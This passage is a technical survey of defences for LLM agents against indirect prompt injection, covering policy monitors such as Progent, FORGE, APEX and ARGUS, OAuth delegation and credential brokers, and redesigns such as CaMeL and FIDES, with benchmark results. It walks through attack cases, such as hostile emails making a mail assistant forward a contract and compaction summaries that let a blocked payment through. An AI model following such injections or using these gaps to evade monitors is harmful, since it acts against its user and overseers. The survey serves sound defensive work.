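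Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT derives its constraints from an initial plan and uses a model to judge departures from that plan. Each cell in the table lists utility without an attack, then the attack success rate.

| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 36.7% / 1.1% |
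| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% / 11.9% | 13.3% / 0% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

Progent still stopped nearly all the attacks, but with GPT-4o the agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 32 with no defence. CaMeL, a redesign, completed none. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

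Mistakes accumulate over longer tasks, but a rough calculation suggests that length is only part of the explanation. If the policy has the same independent chance of being right at each step, keeping 4 of 32 tasks over 7.1 steps implies that this chance is about 75%. At that rate, Progent would have lost almost two-thirds of the utility on AgentDojo's shorter tasks, where Shi and colleagues saw hardly any loss. The open-ended requests and larger set of tools probably also made each decision harder.

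*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the request leaves open. The request fully specifies the task in 18 cases, leaves some arguments open in 30, and leaves the actions themselves open in 12. Even a perfect policy writer could not work out every rule from the request alone for the 42 tasks in the last two groups.

These results may overstate the problem for current agents. Li and colleagues mainly tested older models, because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, although a user might be willing to answer a question to unblock a task.

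### Why the right permissions keep changing

Even simple work can need a new policy for each request. In the GitLab example of Christodorescu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue, then to summarise it. For the summary, the agent still needs to read the page but no longer needs to post anything. If the first policy stays in force, an injection in the issue could make the agent post a comment while preparing the summary.

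The owner could wipe the agent's context and start each request with a new policy. This is secure, but the agent forgets everything it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the new policy has to come from a conversation that already contains text from strangers. Keeping the first policy works poorly. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tasks in a row. The agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 when each request had a new policy.

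Browser agents are also harder to check because many of their tool calls are just clicks and keystrokes. A click at a certain position could post a comment or close an issue, depending on what is on the screen. A rule that allows all clicks is useless, and a rule about positions breaks when the page layout changes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write policies at this level. ceLLMate instead checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to the website, because a request to post a comment looks much the same however the agent clicked. But ceLLMate needs website developers to explain what their requests mean, and predicting the right policy from the user's sentence is still an open problem. Progent does not support graphical interfaces.

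### When a summary replaces the user's words

Writing a new policy for each request creates another weakness in long conversations. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the program around the agent has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Claude Code and Codex then insert the summary as if it were a message from the user. They did this in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in the two products.

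A monitor that bases its policy on the latest user message will treat the summary as the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about her spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it. (Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, so this problem arose only after Fei and colleagues changed it to write one per request.)

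Better models help with part of this. Recent models nearly always marked injected instructions as suspicious when summarizing, and the policy writer then rarely allowed the actions they called for. The summarizing models were much less likely to mark false data. In another test, the user stated her landlord's account number, and a forged notice gave a different number but contained no instructions. She later asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the forged account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

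Fei and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the monitor only the user's original messages, each with a cryptographic tag that proves where it came from. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the monitor blocks every action. In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading a summary. The agents completed 19 of the users' tasks, compared with 18 with the same kind of summary but without this protection.

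The remedy works when the user has stated the account number. If she tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the monitor has to judge whether the notice is genuine. Fei and colleagues prove that when a monitor sees only text, its rejection rate for forged records can exceed its rate for genuine ones by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of record. For a perfect forgery this distance is zero, so the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem still applies when the decision is moved outside the agent.

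### Rules about where information came from

Progent checks a tool call's name and arguments but not what led the agent to make it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that also records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, even through many intermediate steps.

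FORGE could therefore block an email that Progent's rules would allow. Suppose a hostile message makes the mail assistant include a confidential contract in its summary for Tom. Tom is a permitted recipient, but the summary depends on both a stranger's text and confidential information. A legitimate summary of an inbox containing both would depend on them too. If Tom works outside the company, FORGE's rule would block both summaries, and an exception for Tom would allow both.

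Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as systems that label data and track where it flows, and preserved substantially more utility. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants. Someone can write the rules by hand or have FORGE translate them from ordinary language, but a monitor that works correctly will still enforce a mistaken rule.

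*APEX* describes a way to avoid much of the rule-writing. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. For example, the contract might allow one payment, with the account taken from the user's address book and the amount from an invoice. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX tries to reconstruct each argument from those sources and blocks the payment if it cannot. It also plants unique made-up values in parts of the untrusted material that the agent has no reason to use for the task. If one turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information it should have ignored.

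With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks never succeeded on five benchmarks and succeeded 0.56% of the time on a sixth. Three adaptive attacks also failed every time. Utility on AgentDojo was 86.6%, compared with 88.7% for an undefended agent. These excellent results do not cover AgentDyn, which was not among the benchmarks. A contract fixed in advance also cannot fully express a request to carry out the to-do list in an email, the type of task Progent's updates are meant to allow.

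### Checks in the operating system

Coding agents often have a tool that runs any command, which makes rules about tool names fairly useless. The operating system is a more natural place to check the agents' actions, because a command has to go through its core, the kernel, to open a file or a network connection. A basic sandbox uses the kernel to block access to some files and connections. Palumbo and colleagues object that such limits are usually too coarse, since an agent may need a sensitive file for one task and not for the next.

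*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes ARGUS, a system that tries to fit these limits to the task. ARGUS attaches to an unmodified agent on Linux and uses the user's typed request to determine which files and network addresses the agent may use. It pauses risky operations, such as sending data or deleting an existing file, until it has checked them. If a process has read a password file, for instance, ARGUS applies stricter limits to where that process may send data. It stops only the offending process, so the agent can try another approach.

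Simple matching is enough for many of these checks, and a small language model handles the rest. Kashyap and colleagues built their own benchmark of 126 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. ARGUS reduced the average success rate across four models from 54.5% to 25.9%. The rate fell from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1 and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Utility barely changed, although ARGUS raised false alarms in 28% of harmless runs with one model, GLM-5.2.

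ARGUS did well against attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole credentials. It did worst against attacks hidden in files, search results and web pages, where the malicious operations resembled normal work. On three of the four models, only 20% to 47% of those attacks failed. Checks in the kernel can protect a password file well, but they would do little to protect the mail assistant, because it would send both the summary for Tom and the stolen contract through the same connection to the mail provider.

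### Permitted actions with harmful contents

A stranger could also harm the user without making the assistant email anyone new. Suppose the hostile message makes the assistant falsely state in Tom's summary that the roofer has changed bank accounts. The recipient is correct, so Progent allows the email, and Tom may then pay the fraudster. In Progent's published example, the rule for Slack messages fixes the recipient but allows any text.

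The researchers acknowledge this gap, and their low attack success rates mostly don't account for it. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person could not recognise them. *APEX* excludes replies in which the attacker controls only the content, and ARGUS does not cover false information written to a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

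How much this matters depends on the account. The recipient and amount determine most of the harm a payment can do, and ordinary code can check both. Much of the harm from an email or a change to a program can come from its content. A monitor could pass the content to another model for review, but the protection would then depend on that model's judgement.

### How far a monitor can secure an existing agent

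If every payment must pass through the monitor, a correct list of allowed payees makes an existing agent secure, in the strictest sense, against payments to anyone else, and a spending cap limits the damage. Neither rule requires redesigning the agent or depends on the benchmark results.

The benchmark results are more relevant to whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They are encouraging for predictable tasks, where Progent and APEX stopped nearly all attacks with little effect on a capable agent's performance. But researchers have tested monitors against far fewer adaptive attacks than they have used to test filters, and only for the harms the monitors are designed to prevent. On open-ended work, Progent kept successful attacks rare mainly by preventing the agent from doing much.

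Whether these monitors leave the core design unchanged is also debatable. A fixed list of payees clearly does. But a policy that blocks everything at the start of each task, then allows only what the request requires, removes most of the agent's standing access during the task. The agent's code may be unchanged, but in practice this is close to the redesign in which an agent starts each task with no credentials. The strongest experimental results come from such policies, so they are weaker evidence for keeping the core design than the ease of installing a proxy suggests.

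## Analyses of how authority is delegated to agents

A monitor decides whether a tool call may go ahead, but the call also needs a credential to work. Whoever issues the credential can restrict what it permits, how long it lasts and who can use it. The service that receives the call enforces these restrictions, so they still hold if an agent gets around its monitor.

### Four ways to give the mail assistant access

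A user could give an agent her password or let it work in a browser where she is logged in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes such sharing as common. They object that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the user's. An agent that runs on her computer under her account creates the same problem.

A long-lived token is a little safer, because it can carry scopes and the user can revoke it without changing her password. But most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

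A short-lived token can cover one task and expire soon afterwards.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credential so that the assistant doesn't have to. It receives the assistant's request, makes the authenticated call and returns the result. *AI Identity* describes vaults that work this way, and others that return a short-lived token for a single call. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers SUDP, a system in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation and the component holding the credentials carries out only the matching operation.

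### A token exchange, step by step

Short-lived tokens can come from a token exchange, which is an existing extension of OAuth. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the roofer $900:

1. The user signs in to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and allows the assistant to act for her. The assistant receives a token recording this.
2. When it needs to pay, the assistant sends the server this token together with a credential of its own, and asks for a new token for the payment service.
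3. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may make payments for this user.
4. The server issues a token that names the user as the person whose authority is in use and the assistant as the one acting. The token also names the only service that should accept it, a scope such as "create payments", and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes away. A fingerprint in the token binds it to a cryptographic key that the assistant's program holds.
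5. The program sends the payment request with the token and a fresh signature made with the key.
6. The payment service checks the token's origin, expiry, intended service and scope, and checks that the signature matches the key. If everything is in order, it makes the payment.

OAuth token exchange provides a token that names both the user and the agent. Other OAuth extensions restrict the token to one service and bind it to a key. The best-known method of key binding is DPoP.

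The two names matter for accountability because the payment service's log shows that the assistant acted on the user's behalf. The log would name only the user if the assistant borrowed her token, and only the assistant if it used an entirely separate account.

The scope is still the weak part, since "create payments" covers any amount and any payee. A fixed cap only partly fixes this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an agent asked to pay $100 may not pay $499 just because its limit is $500. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry structured details, which could include the roofer's account and the $900. But the account number still has to come from somewhere, and if the assistant takes it from an email, a fraudster may have chosen it.

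Agents also pass work to other agents. The assistant could repeat the exchange for a bookkeeping agent, and the new token would list both agents. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a complementary protocol, notes that every such exchange produces a new token and needs a reachable authorization server. Some other tokens, such as macaroons, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them, so the assistant could restrict its own token before passing it on.

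### Four threats

An attacker could steal the assistant's secret and use it from another machine or at another service. The attacker could also hijack the assistant without taking the secret. A hijacked assistant might request something its current task does not need, or misuse access that the task requires.

| What the assistant holds | Theft of the secret | Reuse elsewhere | Requests beyond the task | Misuse of current access |
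|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's password or session | Exposes the account until she changes the password or ends the session | Usually works | Anything she can do | Possible |
| Long-lived token | Exposes everything in its scopes until she revokes it | Works, unless bound to a key or service | Anything in its scopes | Possible |
| Short-lived task token, bound to a key and a service | Exposes little, and only for minutes | Fails without the key or at another service | Fail if the scope is narrow enough | Possible |
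| Nothing, because a broker makes the call | The assistant has no service credential to steal | No copy to reuse | Fail only if the broker checks them against the task | Possible |

Short-lived tokens and brokers deal well with theft and reuse. If a thief copies a 90-day token at a random moment, the token has 45 days left on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. Even a fresh copy is useless without the key. With a broker, an injection cannot make the assistant reveal the secret, because the assistant never had it. But the broker becomes an attractive target, because it may hold credentials for many accounts.

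Hiding a credential from an agent does not stop the agent from making requests beyond its task. If a broker holds the credential but forwards every request, a hijacked agent has the same access as it would with the password. To block requests beyond the task, the broker needs a policy that fits the task, which is as hard to write for a broker as for any other monitor.

None of the four arrangements stops the last threat. A hostile email takes effect while the assistant is working, when its token is valid, its key is available and the broker accepts its calls. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on shared scientific computers. An agent with a researcher's valid login reads instructions planted in a data file, then leaks data inside its ordinary encrypted requests to its language model. It passes both the login check and the permission check.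 The paper's defence compares the agent's behaviour with a list of what its task should involve. In tests, the list alone detected 75% of attacks, and the defence caught the rest only with added patterns from known injections.

A permitted call can also return a resource that nobody has yet authorised the agent to use. For example, an email that the agent is allowed to read could contain a link that logs the reader in to another service. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate decision about whether the agent may use such a resource.

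### Two kinds of confused deputy

An agent that acts only with its user's permissions avoids one kind of confused deputy problem but not another. It avoids the kind closer to the case of Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a file that its customer had no permission to change.

In the salary example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the agent may read the personnel database but the employee who asks it for everyone's pay may not. The framework represents permissions as a set *R* of pairs, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. An agent that accesses a target is a confused deputy if

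(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

The remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the employee are permitted to take it. A token obtained through token exchange helps because it identifies the employee to the database. The database still has to look up that employee's permissions because, as *Overlaying Governance* points out, OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user but do not define what the user may do.

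Giving an agent its own identity, as companies are usually advised to do, can create a problem when the agent serves many employees. Its account may need more access than any one of them has, but the agent should not use all of that access for everyone who asks.

The hostile email to the mail assistant does not meet the framework's condition, because the user is allowed to read the contract and send it to anyone. Restricting the assistant to the user's permissions therefore does not stop the attack.

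*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* separately defines this second case as indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Software can test for the salary problem by looking up two entries in a table of permissions. To test for the injection, it would have to determine which text caused the action and whether the action serves the task. The framework assigns these judgements to idealised functions that real systems can only approximate.

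Even if every judgement is correct, the definition can allow a legitimate action that contains a harmful detail. In one of the framework's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment card. The framework classes this as a violation because only the user should choose the card. But its formula for a secure action allows an outsider's instruction whenever the action serves the user's task. Ordering the ingredients does, so the formula would allow the purchase. It would probably also allow a payment to a roofer whose invoice contains a fraudster's account number.

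### Two audits of agent software

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and connects it to tools. Two analyses from 2026 examined how much authorization these frameworks provide by default.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The audit asked whether anything checks the values in a tool call, such as the amount and the recipient, before the call takes effect. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checked the values by default. Stripe's toolkit can also use a restricted key, which limits the kinds of operation but not the details of each payment. (The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may have checks of their own.)

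To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted tool call in place of a hijacked model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out on a simulated merchant system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on a list the operator had written in advance. It also blocked 48 handwritten attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model produced in 40 tries. An earlier version of ScopeGate had approved a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the spending-limit check failed to reject.

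Mellafe Zuvic is an independent researcher who tested a personal project, ScopeGate, so those results are weaker evidence than the audit, which anyone can check against the named versions of the code. A companion experiment suggests that cheaper models are more exposed. When an injection presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

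Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, started from a harsher assumption, that the attacker controls everything the model produces. They asked what a system needs if such an agent is never to exceed the authority that someone delegated to it, and arrived at eight requirements:

- a record tracing each agent's authority back to a person
- delegation that can only narrow access
- tokens bound to their holder
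- short-lived credentials
- regular replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a complete log
- enforcement outside the model

The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification of MCP. The three frameworks met none of the paper's eight requirements by default. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several more, although the paper's two assessments of MCP differ on key replacement, revocation and logs. None of nine existing standards met all eight requirements.

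Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code. In 2,000 simulated cases of delegation, a compromised agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took a few millionths of a second per decision. In one test the attacker succeeded by using a stolen token while presenting the victim agent's identity, so key binding is only as secure as that identity.

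The fall from 8,100 actions to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation gave the broker a perfect grant for each task, covering exactly the actions the task needed. No language model took part, and nobody had to work out the grant from a request like "sort out the roofer's invoice", the kind of job Progent failed at on open-ended tasks. The paper also lists the confused deputy among the threats that the broker blocks, but the broker guarantees only that an agent cannot exceed its grant. If the grant allows an email to Tom, the user's business partner, a hijacked agent can still send him false information.

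This study's two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. But two separate analyses reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, and the frameworks are not presented as authorization systems. Their defaults suggest that many agents lack basic controls. Developers can add a check or a broker without changing the core design, so the defaults do not show how secure these agents can be made.

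### Finding the least privilege for a plan

Enforcing least privilege through a broker requires a way to determine which permissions each task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this using the OAuth scopes that services already publish, without relying on a language model's judgment.

In MiniScope, the assistant starts with no permissions. It submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. If *x*ₛ is 1 when the solver selects scope *s* and 0 otherwise, it minimises

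Σ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ,

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope allows each call. The cost of a scope is the number of different operations it permits. Suppose the narrowest scope for reading an event permits 5 operations, and the narrowest for listing calendars permits 4 others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call costs 9. If a third scope covers both calls and permits only 6 operations, the solver chooses that one instead. This is a practical problem, because more than one scope can authorise 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations.

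MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any new scopes, either for one use, for the session, or permanently. The assistant receives a session token that only MiniScope accepts. For each permitted call, MiniScope replaces the token with the user's real credential and forwards the call to the service.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1–6% to the time a task took. Commercial language models given the same job chose the minimum permissions 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. The solver also identified six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails. The companies may have corrected this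 since December 2025.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since deleting every email counts the same as reading one label. It also ignores how much data a scope covers. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events permits more operations than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope treats it as more sensitive. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that there may be no single minimum level of access. For instance, access to one folder and access to one sender's messages might each be enough to find an invoice, though neither includes the other.

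A bigger limitation is that MiniScope finds the least privilege for the assistant's plan, which a hostile email may have influenced. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete that email. The agent revises its plan, MiniScope requests permission to delete messages, and the user refuses. This works only if she notices that the request is unexpected. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were, so they might start approving by reflex. If she has already allowed deletion, no prompt appears. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within granted permissions, such as sending an allowed email to a different person.

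### The state of the standards

NIST is still at the planning stage. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. They limited the first phase to agents that an enterprise controls, which leaves out most personal assistants. The project's current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".) The page summarizes the comments NIST has received, and NIST is still inviting more.

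The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has a draft on agents but no finished standard. The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), treats an agent as a kind of software workload and applies existing standards to it without defining new protocols. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several identity companies. An IETF working group on workload identity has adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a version under the group's own name had replaced it.

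The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, supports the kind of exchange described above, in which a token names both the user and the agent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the foundation, Okta and Cloudflare among the organisations that asked NIST for agents to have distinct identities. The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives applications a standard way to query an outside policy engine about whether to allow an action.

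The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is further along because developers already use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits and says the July release strengthens authorization. The specification requires each token to name the server it is for, which prevents reuse at a different server. It also recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP, not to those that run as local programs. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) adds that a typical deployment can involve several systems and organisations, so its owner has to work out which of them trust which.

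These standards mostly cover who the agent is, whom it acts for and what its token allows, so an agent could comply with all of them and still forward the contract.

### Whether per-task access is a redesign

Key binding, expiry dates and brokers are retrofit controls if the assistant can still use every account at any time. Granting access for one task at a time counts as a redesign, because it removes that standing access.

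*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) puts control of per-task access in the component that issues credentials, which sits between the agent and the services. The agent's code need not change, as with Progent's per-task policies, and the services keep their existing accounts and roles. An owner could install this redesign almost as easily as a retrofit control.

An issuer that grants whatever the assistant asks for would leave the standing access in place. The same paper defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. By that definition, an assistant that can get a payment token just by asking has authority over payments even before it asks. To remove that authority, the issuer has to fix the grant based on the user's request before the assistant reads any mail.

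MiniScope falls between a redesign and a retrofit control, because the assistant requests access and the user decides whether to grant it. It is a redesign for a user who approves access one request at a time, but it soon becomes a retrofit control for one who always chooses "Always allow". In the Gmail simulation, such a user answered only the first few prompts, after which the assistant had permanent access to everything it had requested.

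In a comment on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, posted to an IETF mailing list, Bu (2026) argued for separating the component that uses credentials from the model that plans. If a prompt injection compromises the planning model, the credential component can still enforce a narrower policy. This limits the damage, but the planning model still reads incoming mail and selects among the actions the policy permits.

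*Beyond OAuth* describes a more thorough change, in which each service checks that a call follows from the user's task, including details such as the amount and the recipient. The services would have to support this. Surapani and colleagues warn that it can be unclear how to divide a request into such precise permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. They would judge any least-privilege system by how often it wrongly refuses requests and how much it burdens users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

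Per-task access protects the mail assistant best when the request is narrow. If the user asks for a summary of her unread mail, the assistant gets no payment token, so no email can make it pay anyone. If she asks it to deal with everything in her inbox, it may need to read and send mail, change the calendar and pay bills. Its access for that task would then be almost as broad as standing access.

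## Experiments on agents rebuilt to separate trusted from untrusted data

Narrow credentials give little protection when a task needs access to most of a user's accounts. Other researchers let the agent keep its access but change what the model that chooses its actions can read.

### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

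Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as a variable, $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model cannot send anything.

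The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if it can check that the answer is on a fixed list of options, such as "invoice" or "newsletter". Free text could carry the injection to the privileged model. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats it.

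### Six patterns and what each gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collected six designs, including Willison's. The team, which included researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, thought general-purpose agents built on current models were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Each design takes an ability away from the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

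| Pattern | What the agent can no longer do | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | See the results of its actions; it only picks from a fixed list | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool's results |
| Plan then execute | Change its list of tool calls after reading anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Use tools while reading a document, or read several documents together | The verdict on the document that contains it |
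| Two models | Read untrusted text with the model that has tools | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | Depart from a program it wrote in advance | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Consult the user's prompt after turning it into an action | The choice of that action, if the injection is in the prompt |

The paper suggests the plan, two-model and code patterns for an email and calendar assistant. In one example, the assistant reads the day's calendar and emails the schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can rewrite the message but can't change who receives it.

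### How CaMeL works

The two-model pattern has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If the quarantined model has to find an address in an email, an injection can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends a document to that address without ever seeing it. The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes the gap with four components:

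- A planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it.
- A policy, in ordinary code, checks the tags before each tool call.

(The researchers call the tags capabilities. Hardy's capabilities gave their holder a right of access, whereas these mostly record where data came from and where it may go.)

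Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send the roof contract to the roofer, at the address in his latest email. The planner might write:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="roofer")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the contract", email)
contract = get_file("roof contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model finds the address, which inherits the tag because it came from the email. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the recipient against the policy. The roofer's address is already among the user's trusted contacts, so the interpreter sends the contract.

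Suppose the email contains an injection that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner wrote its program before the assistant opened the email, and no line of that program forwards the inbox. The injection may completely corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be an address.

A cleverer injection makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address. An agent built on Willison's pattern would then send the contract to the stranger. In CaMeL, the address is unknown and came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter follows the policy and stops to ask the user.

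CaMeL would ask the same question if the roofer really had changed his address. It can't tell the two cases apart any better than another agent with the same evidence, so the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe remains. The user now decides, and she might phone the roofer to check.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the design because it does not try to fix AI with more AI. He was less happy that users would have to write and maintain security policies, which he finds difficult despite two decades of work on application security.

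### FIDES and its labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. Information-flow control is an established method of attaching labels to data and restricting where labelled data can go. In FIDES, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent makes something new out of two pieces of data, their labels combine:

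(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

Here *i* is "trusted" only if both *i*₁ and *i*₂ are, and *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ contains the people on both lists of readers.

For example, suppose the contract is trusted, and only the user, her business partner Tom and her lawyer may read it. An email from the roofer is untrusted, and only the user, Tom and the roofer may read it. A summary of the two is then untrusted, and only the user and Tom may read it.

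FIDES checks these labels before each action. Its policies might require that only trusted data influenced a decision to pay, and that every recipient of a message is a permitted reader. The assistant could then send the summary to Tom but not to the roofer, and it could not make a payment based on the summary.

The labels alone would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because once it reads an untrusted email, its whole prompt and every later decision count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, and the planner may open a variable, but doing so restricts its later actions.

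The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question that it must answer in a fixed form. In one of the paper's examples, the planner asks whether an email contains a meeting request, and creates a calendar event if the answer is yes. An answer with *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is far too little to contain an injected command. A policy may therefore allow such an answer to influence an action. But if the question is whether Tom has approved an invoice, an attacker who induces a false "yes" could still get the money released.

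### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL is designed to stop one type of injection, and none of that type succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

FIDES lost more utility to its security checks when it ran on an older model, GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues tested it and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, with and without the label checks. The utility figures below are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

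| Agent | Successful injections | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents, so the security came from the labels and policies. Hiding text in variables recovered 8 percentage points of the lost utility, or 16 with the more capable o1 model. The paper's introduction says that FIDES without checks lowers utility by only 6.3%, but this does not match the GPT-4o results, where the drop is about 24 points.

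The labels in this test were unusually accurate because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. They effectively knew where the attacks would appear, which an owner labelling a real mailbox would not. The zeros therefore show that the checks work when the labels are right.

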